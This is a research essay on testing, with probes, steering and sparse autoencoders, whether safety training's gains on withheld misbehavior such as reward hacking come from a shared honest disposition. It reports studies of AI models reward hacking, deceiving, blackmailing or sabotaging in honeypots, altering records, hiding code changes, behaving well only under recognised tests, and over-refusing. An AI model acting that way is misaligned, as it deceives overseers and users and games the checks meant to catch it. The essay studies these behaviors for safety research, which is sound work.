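# Using model internals to test whether safety gains on withheld kinds of misbehavior come from a shared disposition

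## The question and the explanations to be told apart

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers give it safety training, in which they show it examples of good conduct or reward good answers and penalize bad ones. They usually target particular kinds of misbehavior, but conduct sometimes improves on other kinds too. For example, a developer might train a chat model against deception (creating false beliefs on purpose) and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with their mistakes), but not against reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in a task's scoring, such as by writing code that passes the visible checks without doing the job). The model might still reward hack less after the training, on 25 of 100 coding tasks instead of 40.

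In this example, reward hacking is the *withheld category*, a kind of misbehavior that the developer keeps out of training and uses only for testing. The fall from 40 to 25 is *transfer*, a change in behavior on a withheld category caused by training on other categories. These figures are invented, but *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) found less reward hacking and deception in tests unrelated to health after training that rewarded good conduct in health conversations.

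Different changes inside the model could produce the same figure of 25. The training may have made the model more honest in general, and cheating on a coding task is one form of dishonesty. Some training conversations may have involved code, or taught a style of answer ("here is what I could not do") that also suits a failed coding task. The model may also now give up on hard tasks more often, or behave well whenever a prompt looks like a test. The developer would want to know which explanation is right, because each implies something different about the misbehavior that nobody has thought to test.

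*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes an earlier case of this problem, in which a game-playing agent earned rewards for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. As long as the coin stays there, this agent scores the same as one that seeks coins.

Collecting more scores of the same sort helps less than one might hope. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, studied bad behavior that spreads. They trained five open models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one topic, then counted such answers on that topic and on others. The two rates followed a line,

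$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into the matching point on a standard bell curve and the slope $\beta$ measures how readily the behavior spreads. The fit was close (an $R^2$ of at least 0.9) for all 14 pairs of topics in their main comparison. A line like that forecasts how much will transfer, and it would fit equally well whatever the cause. One of their results does point inward. When they trained only the first three layers of the network on bad medical advice, the slope toward do-it-yourself advice was 0.63; when they trained only the last three, it was 0.37. So the place where the network changes affects how far a behavior spreads, and the score on the trained topic does not reveal that place.

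### Reading and changing activations

As a language model processes text, it computes a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer. Real models have thousands per token and layer, but a toy model with three is enough to show how the tools work.

Suppose the toy model's activations average (4, 5, 1) while it writes deceptive answers and (1, 1, 1) while it writes honest ones. The difference is (3, 4, 0). Dividing by its length, 5, gives d = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the *direction* in activation space along which deceptiveness varies. An activation's position along d is found by multiplying the activation and d entry by entry and adding the products. The deceptive average lies at 6.4 and the honest average at 1.4. Some properties need several directions, which together span a *subspace*.

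A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a property from the activations. In the toy model, it can be a cutoff halfway between the averages, at 3.9. A new answer with activations (3, 4, 2) lies at 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.0, so the probe labels it deceptive. Researchers normally fit the direction and cutoff by logistic regression, then check the probe on fresh examples. For instance, *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) fitted probes for factual truth on 90% of a set of yes/no questions and held back the other 10%.

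A probe shows that information is present, but not whether the model uses it. *Steering* tests this by adding or subtracting a multiple of the direction while the model runs. For example, subtracting 3d from (3, 4, 2) gives (1.2, 1.6, 2). Its component along d is now 2.0, on the honest side of the cutoff, and the researcher checks whether the answers become more honest. *Ablation* removes the component along d entirely, leaving (0, 0, 2), and shows which behavior disappears with it. Any large change can disturb a model, so both methods need a *matched random control*, which is the same intervention on a random direction of equal size.

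Unlike these methods, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) does not start from a property that the researcher chose in advance. It is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few active *features* out of many thousands, and people work out afterward what each feature responds to. An SAE for the toy model might write (3, 4, 2) as 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1), where the first feature is active on deceptive text and the second on computer code.

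Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, used an SAE to look for features tied to human personality traits. They wrote pairs of opposite reactions to the same situation, so that the situation itself could not give the answer away. One feature for conscientiousness was active on 347 of 500 conscientious reactions and 31 of 500 careless ones. After they reworded everything, the counts were 349 and 20, which makes it hard to argue that the feature only tracks vocabulary. They then steered with

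$$h' = h + \alpha\,\phi\,w,$$

where $h$ is the activation, $w$ the feature's direction, $\phi$ the largest value the feature reached during the SAE's training and $\alpha$ the chosen strength. Scaling by $\phi$ keeps the push within the range that the model itself produces.

### Why researchers look for a common representation

Most of the evidence that one cause can lie behind many behaviors comes from models that got worse. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes training OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. The model then gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to code 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. Broad misbehavior that appears after training on one narrow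 kind of bad data is called *emergent misalignment*. In a control, the code was the same, but the users in the training data explicitly asked for it to be insecure, for example for teaching. The broad misbehavior did not appear, so the insecure code alone cannot have caused it.

One explanation, from *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), is that a network learns to simulate many people and characters because it has to model them to predict text well. Later training refines one of these personas, the Assistant, which is the one users mostly deal with. On this view, each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. To forecast the effect of training on an answer y to a prompt x, Marks and colleagues ask "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" Someone who slips vulnerabilities into code unasked is probably careless or malicious in other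 matters too, whereas someone who does it on request is following instructions.

The same reasoning should apply to good behavior. Declining to flatter or mislead is evidence of an honest character, and such a character rarely cheats on coding tasks. If the network stores that character in one place and uses it in every situation, a researcher should be able to find it.

Researchers have found something like a shared disposition for bad behavior. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes an SAE feature in GPT-4o that became more active after training on incorrect answers. In ordinary text, the feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering toward it produced misaligned answers in the original model, and steering away from it reduced them in the misaligned models. The paper's closest evidence that good behavior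 spreads is that training on 120 examples of secure code brought a model misaligned by insecure code back to 0% misaligned answers. This shows that a misaligned model can be repaired, but not that safety training strengthens a matching good character in a healthy model.

Marks and colleagues give two reasons for caution about this account. First, features inherited from the first stage of training may be easier to interpret than features that arise later, in which case researchers would find personas partly because their tools detect personas more easily. Second, a model could produce deceptive output without simulating a deceptive character. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, and developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to give the same denials through different internals, either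 by simulating Alice lying or by switching to Bob, who would be telling the truth, whenever the Olympics come up.

Training on a narrow behavior does not have to change a model's behavior more broadly. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) found that a model can represent both a narrow and a general version of misalignment, but that the general version fits the training data better and is more robust to perturbation. The general version therefore seems to be the easier solution, at least for bad behavior. Whether the same is true of honesty has to be tested.

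### What each explanation predicts

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) argues that a persona explanation gains support from an intervention whose outcome it predicts differently from rival explanations. Applying that rule to the opening case requires a further category of misbehavior that differs from the training data in both topic and format. The developer trained on chats about everyday matters, so the further category could be unauthorized access. For example, during a long series of file operations, the model comes across an administrator's password that it has no permission to use but that would let it finish sooner.

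Under a **shared disposition**, one tendency of the model shapes its behavior across many categories, including ones it was never trained on. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* similarly defines personas as "collections of correlated propensities", but says the concept may not match any real division inside the model. If this explanation is right, training on deception and training on sycophancy should move the activations along the same direction, including on coding prompts. Setting that direction back to its state before training should undo much of the gain on reward hacking, while a matched random control should not. Restoring the direction should also reduce the gain on unauthorized access.

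**Surface overlap** is similarity of format, wording, topic or answer style between the training and test material. It affects even emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues trained models on number sequences full of figures such as 666 and 911, and misaligned answers were most common when the test questions imitated the layout of the training examples. Models trained on insecure code also gave more misaligned answers when asked to answer in the form of Python code. If overlap explains the fall in reward hacking, the internal changes should appear on coding prompts that look like the training chats and fade on prompts that do not. Resetting a direction for honesty should leave the gain mostly intact, and the rate of unauthorized access should not change.

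A related but less obvious explanation doesn't require any resemblance in the text. Training may alter directions that happen to serve several behaviors at once, which Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, calls the accumulation account. This can produce the same behavior on the further category as a shared disposition would, so only internal evidence could distinguish the two.

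The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is **a shared cause of another kind**, such as general caution or *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. As with a shared disposition, a single representation would change across categories, and resetting it would undo the gain. Unauthorized access might well fall too, because a cautious model abandons the file task before it reaches the password. The difference is in where else the representation is active. A representation of caution should also respond to harmless requests that the model now declines, and a representation of being tested should respond to signs of a test whether or not the model has an opportunity to misbehave.

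The choice of tasks can also help tell these explanations apart. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) pairs questionnaire items so that a real trait moves the two answers in opposite directions, while a habit of answering a certain way moves them in the same direction. A developer could similarly pair a task in which honesty means declining with one in which it means speaking up, such as reporting an error that the user has missed. An honest model would decline the first task and speak up in the second, while a merely cautious one would hold back in both. To test for evaluation awareness, the developer could compare prompts that look like tests with prompts that look like ordinary use.

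These causes can operate together. If misbehavior falls by 15 tasks, a shared disposition might account for 6 of them, and caution and overlap for the rest. Later tests therefore estimate a *mediated share*, the part of a gain that disappears when researchers restore a given representation to its state before training.

### A representation is not yet a disposition

If a researcher finds a direction that predicts honest answers and changes them when used for steering, that establishes a claim about a representation. The further claim that the model has become more honest is about a disposition, so it also covers situations nobody has tested. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes the same requirement in philosophical accounts that explain beliefs and desires through dispositions, which must hold across actual and possible circumstances.

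Psychology has a compact way to write the difference. *Personas Are Not People* (2026), drawing on theories of human personality, splits behavior into

$$Y = \tau + s(X) + \varepsilon,$$

a stable level $\tau$, a response $s(X)$ to the situation $X$, and noise. Safety training might raise $\tau$, which would show everywhere, or it might change $s(X)$ only for situations like those in the training. One test on one withheld category cannot separate the two. The situational part can be large. When *EigenBench* (2025) combined five models with five persona prompts, the prompt accounted for 79% of the variance in the resulting scores and the model for 21%.

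A direction inside the network may not be a disposition, because the network may need it to describe other people. A model that writes convincing villains has to represent villainy, and steering along that representation will produce villainous behavior. This shows what the model can do when steered, but not that safety training moved the model along that direction or that the model is in that state without steering.

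What a direction represents can also change during a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues replayed a conversation about machine consciousness to Google's Gemma 3 and tracked the readings of their factuality probe. The readings for basic science questions held steady, but those for questions about the model's own experience flipped, so that answers which had registered as false now registered as true. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the readings alternated depending on which side the model was playing. Steering along the same direction sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation. These experiments concern truth rather than safety training, but the meaning of an honesty probe's readings could change in the same way if the probe is fitted on short prompts and applied to long agent tasks.

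Behavior can also improve while a plausible representation stays the same. In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026), training four models on moral judgments alone did not change how they grouped moral actions internally. A method that trained the grouping directly raised its correlation with human judgments from about 0.05 to between 0.24 and 0.28. Finding no change in one representation is therefore weak evidence that nothing general has changed, because the researcher may have picked the wrong one.

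Experiments that deliberately vary the context show most clearly what it means for a tendency to carry into new contexts. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 120 models, each under one of 15 system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation), to show one of four behaviors, including sycophancy and reward hacking. The behaviors were mostly unwanted or odd, so the study bears on how such habits spread. Some stayed with the training prompt, while others appeared under every prompt. Behaviors were more confined to the training prompt when that prompt's activations, measured before training, were further from those of the model's default assistant. The correlation was 0.72 for one of the two starting models and 0.59 for the other.

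Zhao and colleagues then replaced the trained models' activations with those of the untrained models, one layer at a time. For behaviors tied to one prompt, replacing activations at that prompt's tokens removed more of the effect, but for behaviors that had spread, replacing them at the tokens that open every assistant reply removed more. If good behavior works the same way, a safety gain that comes from a shared disposition should also depend on the activations at those opening tokens.

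## Establishing that there is transfer to explain

Swapping activations between models takes a lot of work, and it can explain a gain only if the gain is real. In the opening example, the developer first has to show that the safety training caused the fall in reward hacking from 40 tasks to 25, and that the training data contained no examples of reward hacking.

### What a before-and-after comparison misses

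Any further training changes a model, so some of the improvement after safety training may have nothing to do with the safety data. To measure how much, the developer can train a second copy from the same starting point and for just as long, but only on ordinary data. This copy is called a *compute-matched baseline*. Suppose the starting model reward hacks on 40 tasks, the safety-trained model on 25, and the baseline on 30. The baseline improved on 10 tasks without any safety data, so only 5 of the safety-trained model's 15 count as transfer.

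Researchers who study the spread of bad behavior make a similar comparison. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) measures emergent misalignment as the difference between a model trained on insecure code and one trained on secure code, because narrow training of any kind can worsen a model's conduct. It cites a finding that harmless training alone raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51%. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out a further problem with running a safety benchmark only once, after training. The score combines how the model already behaved, what it learned about the trained topic, and what spread beyond that topic.

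The training data can also include the withheld category by accident. A training example labeled "harassment" may also involve a weapon, so someone has to read the examples and not just their labels. Test questions need a similar check, because they can overlap with the trained topic. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) gives the example of "How do I make a quick buck?", a standard test question for emergent misalignment. A model trained on risky financial advice will answer it badly even if its misbehavior hasn't spread beyond finance. The paper therefore counts a bad answer as emergent misalignment only when a classifier places it outside the trained topic.

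Luck becomes a problem when there are many tests. If training had no effect at all, 53 tests at the usual 5% threshold would still produce two or three "significant" changes. The usual remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q,$$

and accepts the first $k$ results. This keeps the expected share of false findings among them at or below $q$. In the opening example, the fall from 40 to 25 has a p-value of about 0.022. It would pass at the 5% level as the only test, but as one of 53 it would pass only if at least 23 others passed too.

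Evaluations need to report regressions as well as gains. A model that lies less but resists correction more has not simply acquired a better character, and a list of improvements alone would hide that.

### OpenAI's beneficial-trait training

The best-controlled evidence that good behavior spreads comes from Jagadeesh and colleagues. They did several training runs, including one on health conversations, using reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model's better answers. For the main run, a language model wrote conversations that each tested one of fifteen "beneficial traits" in one of twelve domains. The traits include truthfulness, openness to correction and planning around risks, and the domains range from medicine to creative writing. A test of truthfulness might require the model being trained to correct an unsupported medical claim, or to separate measured results from assumed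 ones in a scientific analysis.

The team replaced 5% of a standard RL data mix with these conversations. The baseline had the same starting point and compute, but only standard data. On new conversations about seven of the traits, the trained model scored 0.607 and the baseline 0.406, which shows that the training worked. The evidence of transfer comes from 53 other evaluations, built independently of the training data, on subjects such as deception, scheming, reward hacking and health. The trained model did better on 44 of them, and the average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, 30 improvements and 3 regressions were significant.

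Chance would not produce a split of 30 against 3. But the paper's text does not name the three evaluations that got worse, and they matter because a generally better disposition should not make any kind of misbehavior more common. The error bars reflect variation across test samples, not across repeated training runs, so they show that these two models differ but not how much the result would vary if OpenAI trained both again.

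Two more runs separated the training topics from the test topics. In the first, the 5% was all health conversations, and the model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. Fourteen gains and one regression were significant, and the average gain was 11.3 points. The score for not reward hacking on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The score for avoiding deception in the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer) rose from 0.595 to 0.663. A general misalignment score rose from 0.840 to 0.877, which could be chance (p = 0.27). The second run left out all health and science conversations, and the model still improved on ten health and mental-health evaluations.

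To test whether the difficult situations in the conversations were enough to produce the gains, the team trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the model with the trait reward improved on seven. The prompts alone therefore cannot explain the gains. However, the gains might still come from habits that the trait reward favors, such as stating uncertainty, which could also earn points on an unrelated evaluation.

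More frequent refusal is a more serious rival explanation. The trained model refused 23.9% of the prompts in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and its refusals in everyday chats rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. The team therefore repeated the comparison on only the prompts that both models answered. The trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, with an average gain of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1.

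That average is less reassuring than it looks, because seven of the 20 evaluations test the trained traits themselves. Their gains average 0.20, while those of the other 13 average 0.06 and vary a good deal:

| Evaluation (higher is better) | Baseline, refusals excluded | Trait-trained, refusals excluded | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding tasks (reward hacking) | 0.145 | 0.364 | 3.4% to 1.7% |
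| Deceptive tool use | 0.050 | 0.122 | 14.5% to 30.6% |
| Chain-of-thought deception | 0.613 | 0.610 | 11.5% to 17.7% |
| Anti-scheming | 0.549 | 0.551 | 27.3% to 37.4% |

With refusals excluded, the gains on chain-of-thought deception and scheming are essentially zero. Reward hacking is the clearest case of transfer, since the score more than doubled while refusals became rarer. It is therefore a better starting point than deception for tracing a gain through the model's internals. The reward hacking result still needs to be repeated, because the two models misbehaved at similar rates on impossible coding tasks (49.7% and 47.3%) in a separate analysis of how easily a monitor could catch misbehavior.

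Excluding refusals also changes the sample, because the remaining prompts may be milder. Nor does it remove all overcaution, since a model can be overcautious without refusing.

Sixteen of the 53 evaluations that Jagadeesh and colleagues ran use prompts drawn from real users, which look less like tests. The trained model did better than the baseline on 14 of those, but by only 3.6 points on average. It also scored 4.7 points higher on graduate-level science questions and 7.1 points higher on a software engineering benchmark, so greater capability could account for part of the gain on evaluations that reward knowledge.

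The last experiments tested how well the good behavior holds up under pressure. A prompt to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the baseline's average score on five health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trained model's from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt to act as a helpful medical adviser raised both scores by about the same amount, so the trained model had not stopped responding to instructions in general.

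The team then trained models to give bad medical advice, which normally causes emergent misalignment. On three alignment evaluations unrelated to health, the trait-trained model's score fell by 0.10 on average and the comparison model's by 0.36. But the comparison model had not gone through any RL, and ordinary RL might make a model just as resistant. To find out, the team would have needed to include the compute-matched baseline from the earlier experiments.

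### Narrow training on four ethical constitutions

While those runs withheld topics, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) withheld categories of harmful request in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*. They started from Mistral 7B, a small open model, which they had trained only to be helpful. It gave harmful answers to 92.1% of the requests they took from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark.

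They wrote four constitutions, or lists of principles. Three follow schools of ethics: consequentialism, which judges acts by their results; deontology, which judges them by duties; and virtue ethics, which judges them by character. The fourth describes a "subordinate" agent that takes its goals from humans. A larger model criticized and rewrote harmful answers until they fit one of the constitutions. Each narrow model was then trained on 500 ordinary helpful examples and 500 rewritten answers, either all about harassment or all about illegal acts.

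The withheld category was chemical and biological weapons for the harassment models and misinformation for the illegal-acts models. Two AI judges, Claude and Gemini, read 700 candidate prompts for each training set. They found chemical or biological content in two harassment prompts, which the team removed, and no misinformation in the illegal-acts prompts. The table gives the share of requests that received a harmful answer.

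| Constitution | Chemical/biological requests, after harassment training | Chemical/biological requests, after illegal-acts training | Misinformation requests, after illegal-acts training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 97.6% | 97.6% | 90.7% |
| Consequentialist | 31.9% | 8.6% | 24.4% |
| Deontological | 36.7% | 4.8% | 15.2% |
| Virtue-ethical | 44.3% | 8.1% | 13.3% |
| Subordinate | 44.3% | 14.3% | 28.9% |

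The first and third columns of results are the real tests of transfer, and the gains there are large. The middle column is informative because, with the same number of examples, harmful answers about chemical and biological matters fell much further when the training concerned crime than when it concerned harassment. Crime is closer to the chemical and biological category, where one test prompt asks where to buy party drugs, which is also a request for help with something illegal. Surface overlap predicts that transfer weakens as subjects become less similar, although a shared disposition might also have its strongest effect on subjects close to those in training.

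Two features of the design limit what can be concluded from the gains. The study compared the trained models with the starting model, not with a copy trained for as long on harmless material. The judge also counted every refusal as safe, and the rewritten answers mostly decline the request, so the models may have learned to decline anything that sounds bad. The helpful examples in the training data should have limited this, but neither HarmBench nor the study's other evaluation includes harmless requests that would reveal overcautious refusals.

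Del Pinal and colleagues used that other evaluation, a questionnaire, to test whether training had produced four distinct ethical characters or one generic good assistant. The model reads 360 statements about ethics and deference to authority and answers whether it would say each one. For about half of the statements, agreement counts against the view in question. A generic good assistant should answer similarly whichever constitution shaped its training.

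The answers differed. After harassment training, the consequentialist model sided with utilitarianism (a form of consequentialism) on 84% of the relevant items, up from 61% for the starting model, and with deontology on 32%, down from 63%. The deontological model sided with deontology on 96% and with utilitarianism on 35%. To summarize such shifts, the study subtracts the average change on the other three views from the change on the model's own view:

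$$V = \Delta_{\text{own}} - \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \Delta_3\right).$$

For the consequentialist model, this gives 23 − (−31 − 17 − 18.3)/3 = 45.1 points. The deontological model scores 44.1, but the virtue-ethical and subordinate models score 9.3 and 8.0, and both of these scores fall slightly below zero after illegal-acts training. The evidence for a specific character is therefore strong for two of the four constitutions. The starting model already agreed with 93% of the virtue-ethics items, so training had little room to raise agreement with them.

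Even for those two, the questionnaire is close to the training data. In one training example, the deontological answer is a refusal to help ruin a coworker's reputation because doing so would violate "categorical moral prohibitions against using others merely as means to our own ends." A model trained on hundreds of such answers could endorse deontological statements because it has picked up the vocabulary. The results are evidence against a single generic assistant, as Del Pinal and colleagues argue, but they do not show that the model refuses to help with weapons because of the deontological character.

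### Better test scores without broader improvement

Anthropic's experience shows that a good result on one test can mislead. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used *honeypots*, staged scenarios in which an AI agent could reach its goal by misbehaving, in this case by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

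The team first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, but its rate of misbehavior on the honeypots fell only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, and to about 1% with a larger dataset of this kind. However, training on scenarios so similar to the honeypots did not reduce misbehavior on a separate automated audit that the team had held out. The training had made the honeypots less useful as a warning without making the model much safer.

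In another dataset, the user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Training on three million tokens of this "difficult advice" improved the honeypot score as much as training on a honeypot dataset 28 times larger, and the resulting model did better on the audit. Two training sets can therefore produce the same improvement on one test but different improvements on another.

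The quality of the training answers matters as well as their distance from the test. Claude had rewritten each advice answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have. When the team skipped that step, the model still misbehaved in 19% of the honeypots, even though the data was just as far from them. Because the advice and honeypot datasets differ in both answer quality and distance from the test, comparing them cannot separate the effects of the two.

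Production models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on synthetic honeypots and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. In later work on other simulated workplaces, Anthropic describes AI agents that altered records or hid a code change.

In a smaller result that bears directly on the persona explanation, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in the research-sabotage scenario when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model then partly drops its safety-trained character and falls back on what it learned from fiction about AIs. That would be a shared disposition with a limited range. But a different name also makes the prompt less like the safety data, so surface overlap could explain the difference too.

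### Whether good scores go together

If one disposition influences many kinds of conduct, models that do well on one evaluation should tend to do well on others. Jagadeesh and colleagues looked for this pattern in the scores of 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations. The rank correlation between pairs of evaluations averaged 0.107. When they shuffled the scores at random, the average almost always fell between −0.019 and 0.029, so the correlation is real but very weak.

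They also computed the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. It accounted for 28.2% of that variation. With so few models, even shuffled scores gave 15.3% to 20.8%, so that range is a better baseline than zero. Removing the effect of general capability lowered the average correlation to 0.063 but left the component's share almost unchanged, at 28.8%. When they left out an evaluation and computed the component from the rest, it partly predicted how the models ranked on the omitted evaluation, with an average correlation of 0.288.

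Evaluations of the same misbehavior can produce scores that are not strongly correlated, as EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks do for reward hacking. This may be due more to the evaluations than to the models, and it is a reason to measure a withheld category in more than one way.

Results from larger samples of models are less consistent. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios and found one general factor, with self-preservation as the main exception. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found three factors in the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted the data poorly, while three explained 77%. One of the three was strictness about refusing, which had almost no correlation with truthfulness (0.01). So when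 safety scores do rise and fall together, they may reflect a shared tendency to refuse rather than good character.

Scores might also correlate across models simply because some developers put more effort into safety than others. A developer that trains separately against deception, sycophancy and reward hacking will produce a model that scores well on all three, even if the three improvements have nothing in common inside the network. Correlations across models cannot rule out this explanation. The weak factor in OpenAI's data makes it reasonable to look for a common cause, but it does not identify one or show how much of a particular gain such a cause would explain.

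### What the behavioral controls leave open

Jagadeesh and colleagues question how far their evaluations are from the training data. A test of reward hacking in code looks nothing like a conversation about truthfulness, but they say both may depend on the same underlying tendency toward honesty. They regard this as both a caveat and part of their central hypothesis that good behavior may have few underlying dimensions, so that training on a handful of traits improves many scores.

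The same point makes it hard to say what their training withheld. One of the fifteen traits is "constraint-honest pragmatism", which means pursuing the real goal without quietly breaking the rules that make the task legitimate, and that is close to a definition of not reward hacking. The coding tests were new in format and subject, but perhaps not in the kind of misbehavior they measure. A stricter experiment would withhold traits instead of domains. For instance, it could reward only fairness and calm handling of conflict, then measure reward hacking.

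Even a clean result from that experiment could have several causes, including a general caution that stops short of refusal. All three training studies measured what models write and do, not how their internals changed. In their summary, Jagadeesh and colleagues list how models represent the traits as a question for future research.

The trait-trained model and its baseline would be good models to compare first, because they share a starting point and 95% of their training data. Most differences between their activations should therefore come from the remaining 5%. The model trained with the helpfulness reward provides a further check, because it was trained on the same conversations but showed no significant transfer. If its activations shifted just as far along a given direction, that shift cannot by itself explain the trait-trained model's gains.

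## Looking for a common direction with probes

The simplest internal test is to check whether the categories share a direction. In the opening example, if the same representation also underlies reward hacking, a probe fitted only to deception and sycophancy should separate cheating solutions to coding tasks from honest ones. A good score would not by itself explain the safety gain, because the shared direction may have existed before the safety training and played no part in the change. But it would give the developer a specific direction to track and, later, to intervene on.

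### From contrast pairs to a test

The developer starts with *contrast pairs*, texts that differ in the misbehavior and in as little else as possible. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) built such pairs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open chat model from Meta, in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. In their deception pairs, the system prompt describes the assistant as either honest or deceptive, and the assistant begins the same true statement in both texts. In their sycophancy pairs, a professor states a belief, such as that Bishkek is in Germany, and the assistant either agrees or corrects it. A reward-hacking pair could be two programs for the same task, one that solves it and one that only recognizes the inputs used in the tests.

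The next choice is which tokens the probe reads. Bajwa and Poesio excluded the system prompt in the deception pairs, because a probe could otherwise score perfectly by detecting the word "deceptive." In the sycophancy pairs, the replies shared a template and differed mainly at the end, so probes that read only the last token did better than probes that averaged over the whole reply.

The best layer also varies by behavior. Of the model's 32 layers, layer 12 was best for detecting deception and layer 19 for sycophancy. Bajwa and Poesio chose these layers using only the training pairs. If the developer instead picked the layer and token position that worked best on reward hacking, that choice would look good partly by luck, because it would be the best of a hundred or so combinations.

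With the layer and tokens fixed, the direction for each category is the normalized difference between two averages:

$$v = \frac{\bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}}{\lVert \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-} \rVert},$$

where $\bar h^{+}$ is the average activation on texts with the misbehavior and $\bar h^{-}$ the average on texts without it. The developer also fits a logistic-regression probe to the deception and sycophancy pairs together, then applies it unchanged to the reward-hacking pairs.

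The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen example of the misbehavior gets a higher probe reading than a randomly chosen example without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose two cheating programs get readings of 5.0 and 3.2, and two honest ones get 3.6 and 1.4. The cheating program has the higher reading in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75.

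The AUROC depends only on the order of the readings, so the developer doesn't need a cutoff. This helps because cutoffs transfer poorly from one collection of requests to another. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) set a cutoff that caught 90% of the unsafe requests in one collection, but it caught only 19% to 34% of those in another.

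Finally, the developer repeats the test on the model before safety training, the model after it and the compute-matched baseline. All three should read the same stored texts, since a model that now cheats less would otherwise produce different examples. This shows whether the direction still has the same meaning. To find out whether training moved the model along it, the developer compares average activations on new coding prompts:

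$$\Delta s = (\bar h_{\text{after}} - \bar h_{\text{before}}) \cdot v.$$

If the toy model's average moves from (3, 4, 2) to (2, 3, 2) and the deception direction v is (0.6, 0.8, 0), then Δs = −0.6 − 0.8 = −1.4, a shift toward honesty. If the safety gains come from a shared disposition, this shift should be larger than in the baseline.

### Measuring overlap

Two directions can also be compared without a probe, by their cosine similarity:

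$$\cos(v_1, v_2) = \frac{v_1 \cdot v_2}{\lVert v_1 \rVert \, \lVert v_2 \rVert}.$$

It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For subspaces, the matching measure is the average share of one subspace's squared length that lies inside the other. If the columns of $U$ are $k$ perpendicular unit directions that span one subspace, and the columns of $V$ are $m$ such directions for the other, then

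$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{m} \lVert U^{\top} V \rVert_F^2,$$

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. For a random subspace of rank $k$ in $d$ dimensions, the expected overlap is $k/d$.

Suppose the toy model's mean differences are (3, 4, 0) for deception, (4, 3, 0) for sycophancy and (2, 2, 1) for reward hacking. The cosine between deception and reward hacking is (6 + 8)/(5 × 3) = 0.93. Deception and sycophancy together span the plane of the first two coordinates, which contains (4 + 4)/9 = 0.89 of the reward-hacking direction's squared length. This is not far above chance, since a random plane in three dimensions would contain 2/3 on average. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a random plane would contain only 2/4,096 on average, or about 0.0005.

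In a space with 4096 dimensions, the cosine between two directions can be well above chance and still be small. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) found an average cosine of about 0.09 between directions for the five main human personality traits in Llama-3.1-8B. Two directions with that cosine share less than 1% of their squared length.

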